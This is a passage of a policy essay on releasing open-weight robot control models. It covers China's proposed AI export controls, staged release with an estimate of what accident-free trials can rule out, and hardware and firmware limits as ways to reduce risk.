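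China might restrict its own developers. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping, China's leader, called in July for both open source and "security and controllability", and concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance them. In October, the government proposed export controls on advanced AI. The draft's thresholds include $10^{26}$ training calculations and two trillion parameters, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

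Robot models are far below both figures. Praxis-1, a large one, has 27 billion parameters, about one seventy-fourth of the limit. But the draft also covers models in the world's top ten on "relevant leaderboards". If officials counted robot benchmarks as relevant, the best Chinese VLAs could need approval for export. Otherwise the rules probably would not apply to them.

The argument justifies releasing a model only if it is no more capable than what is already public, so a company with a much better robot policy cannot use it. No one can easily tell how much better the closed robot models are. NTIA wanted the government to track how long open models take to match closed ones, which it called the "policymaking runway". Nobody appears to have measured this for robots. Outsiders cannot run Google's action models, so measuring it would require Google's help.

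### Staged release buys time to learn

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers first offer a model without releasing its weights, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tying each step of a staged release to testable safety criteria. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats staged release only as an initial filter for the most foreseeable harms.

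Runway and Physical Intelligence did a short version of this with partners, and Runway's lasted about two months. Google's tester programme is much longer and has no announced end.

In one respect staging suits robots better than chatbots. Misuse of a language model may stay hidden, but a tester will notice when an arm breaks a glass. The difficulty is that serious accidents are rare and early testers have few robots. Suppose three partners each ran ten robots for eight hours a day over 60 days, and nobody got hurt. That is 14,400 hours. If accidents happen at a steady rate $r$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-rT}$, which falls to 5% when

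$$r = \frac{3}{T} = \frac{3}{14{,}400} \approx \frac{1}{4{,}800}$$

A trial with no accidents could therefore not rule out a rate of one accident every 4,800 hours. At that rate, a thousand robots each working 2,000 hours a year would have more than 400 accidents a year. Developers can learn faster by also counting near misses, such as excessive force or unexpected contact, as Fan and colleagues did in simulation.

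Testers learn little about how robots will behave after strangers fine-tune the model for other jobs. Staged release is still worthwhile because it exposes common faults with little effort, while the developer can still warn everyone who has the model. The extra time is useful only if the developer decides beforehand what it wants to find out and what result would lead it to publish the weights.

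### Hardware, distance and accidents

A robot can hurt only the people near it, so the hardware limits how much harm one release can do. Tse and colleagues describe a similar barrier for the largest open language models, which need so much computing power that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-funded groups. For VLAs, the barrier is access to a strong robot, and it will weaken if such robots become common in homes.

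The barrier does less to prevent accidents, since nearly everyone who downloads a VLA has a robot or plans to get one. The language model debate has focused on deliberate attacks, and the tests Amodei wants would look for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Those tests would not catch a policy that puts a power bank on a hot stove because someone asked it to. HazardArena divides such dangers into seven categories, including fire, chemicals, contaminated food and electricity. A mandatory test for robot models would need a similar list.

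NTIA remarked that the most effective way to reduce a risk is often to act downstream of the weights, such as by controlling physical materials. This applies especially well to robots, because every robot policy acts through a manufactured machine. Force limits in the machine's firmware, for example, protect people whether the model is open or closed.
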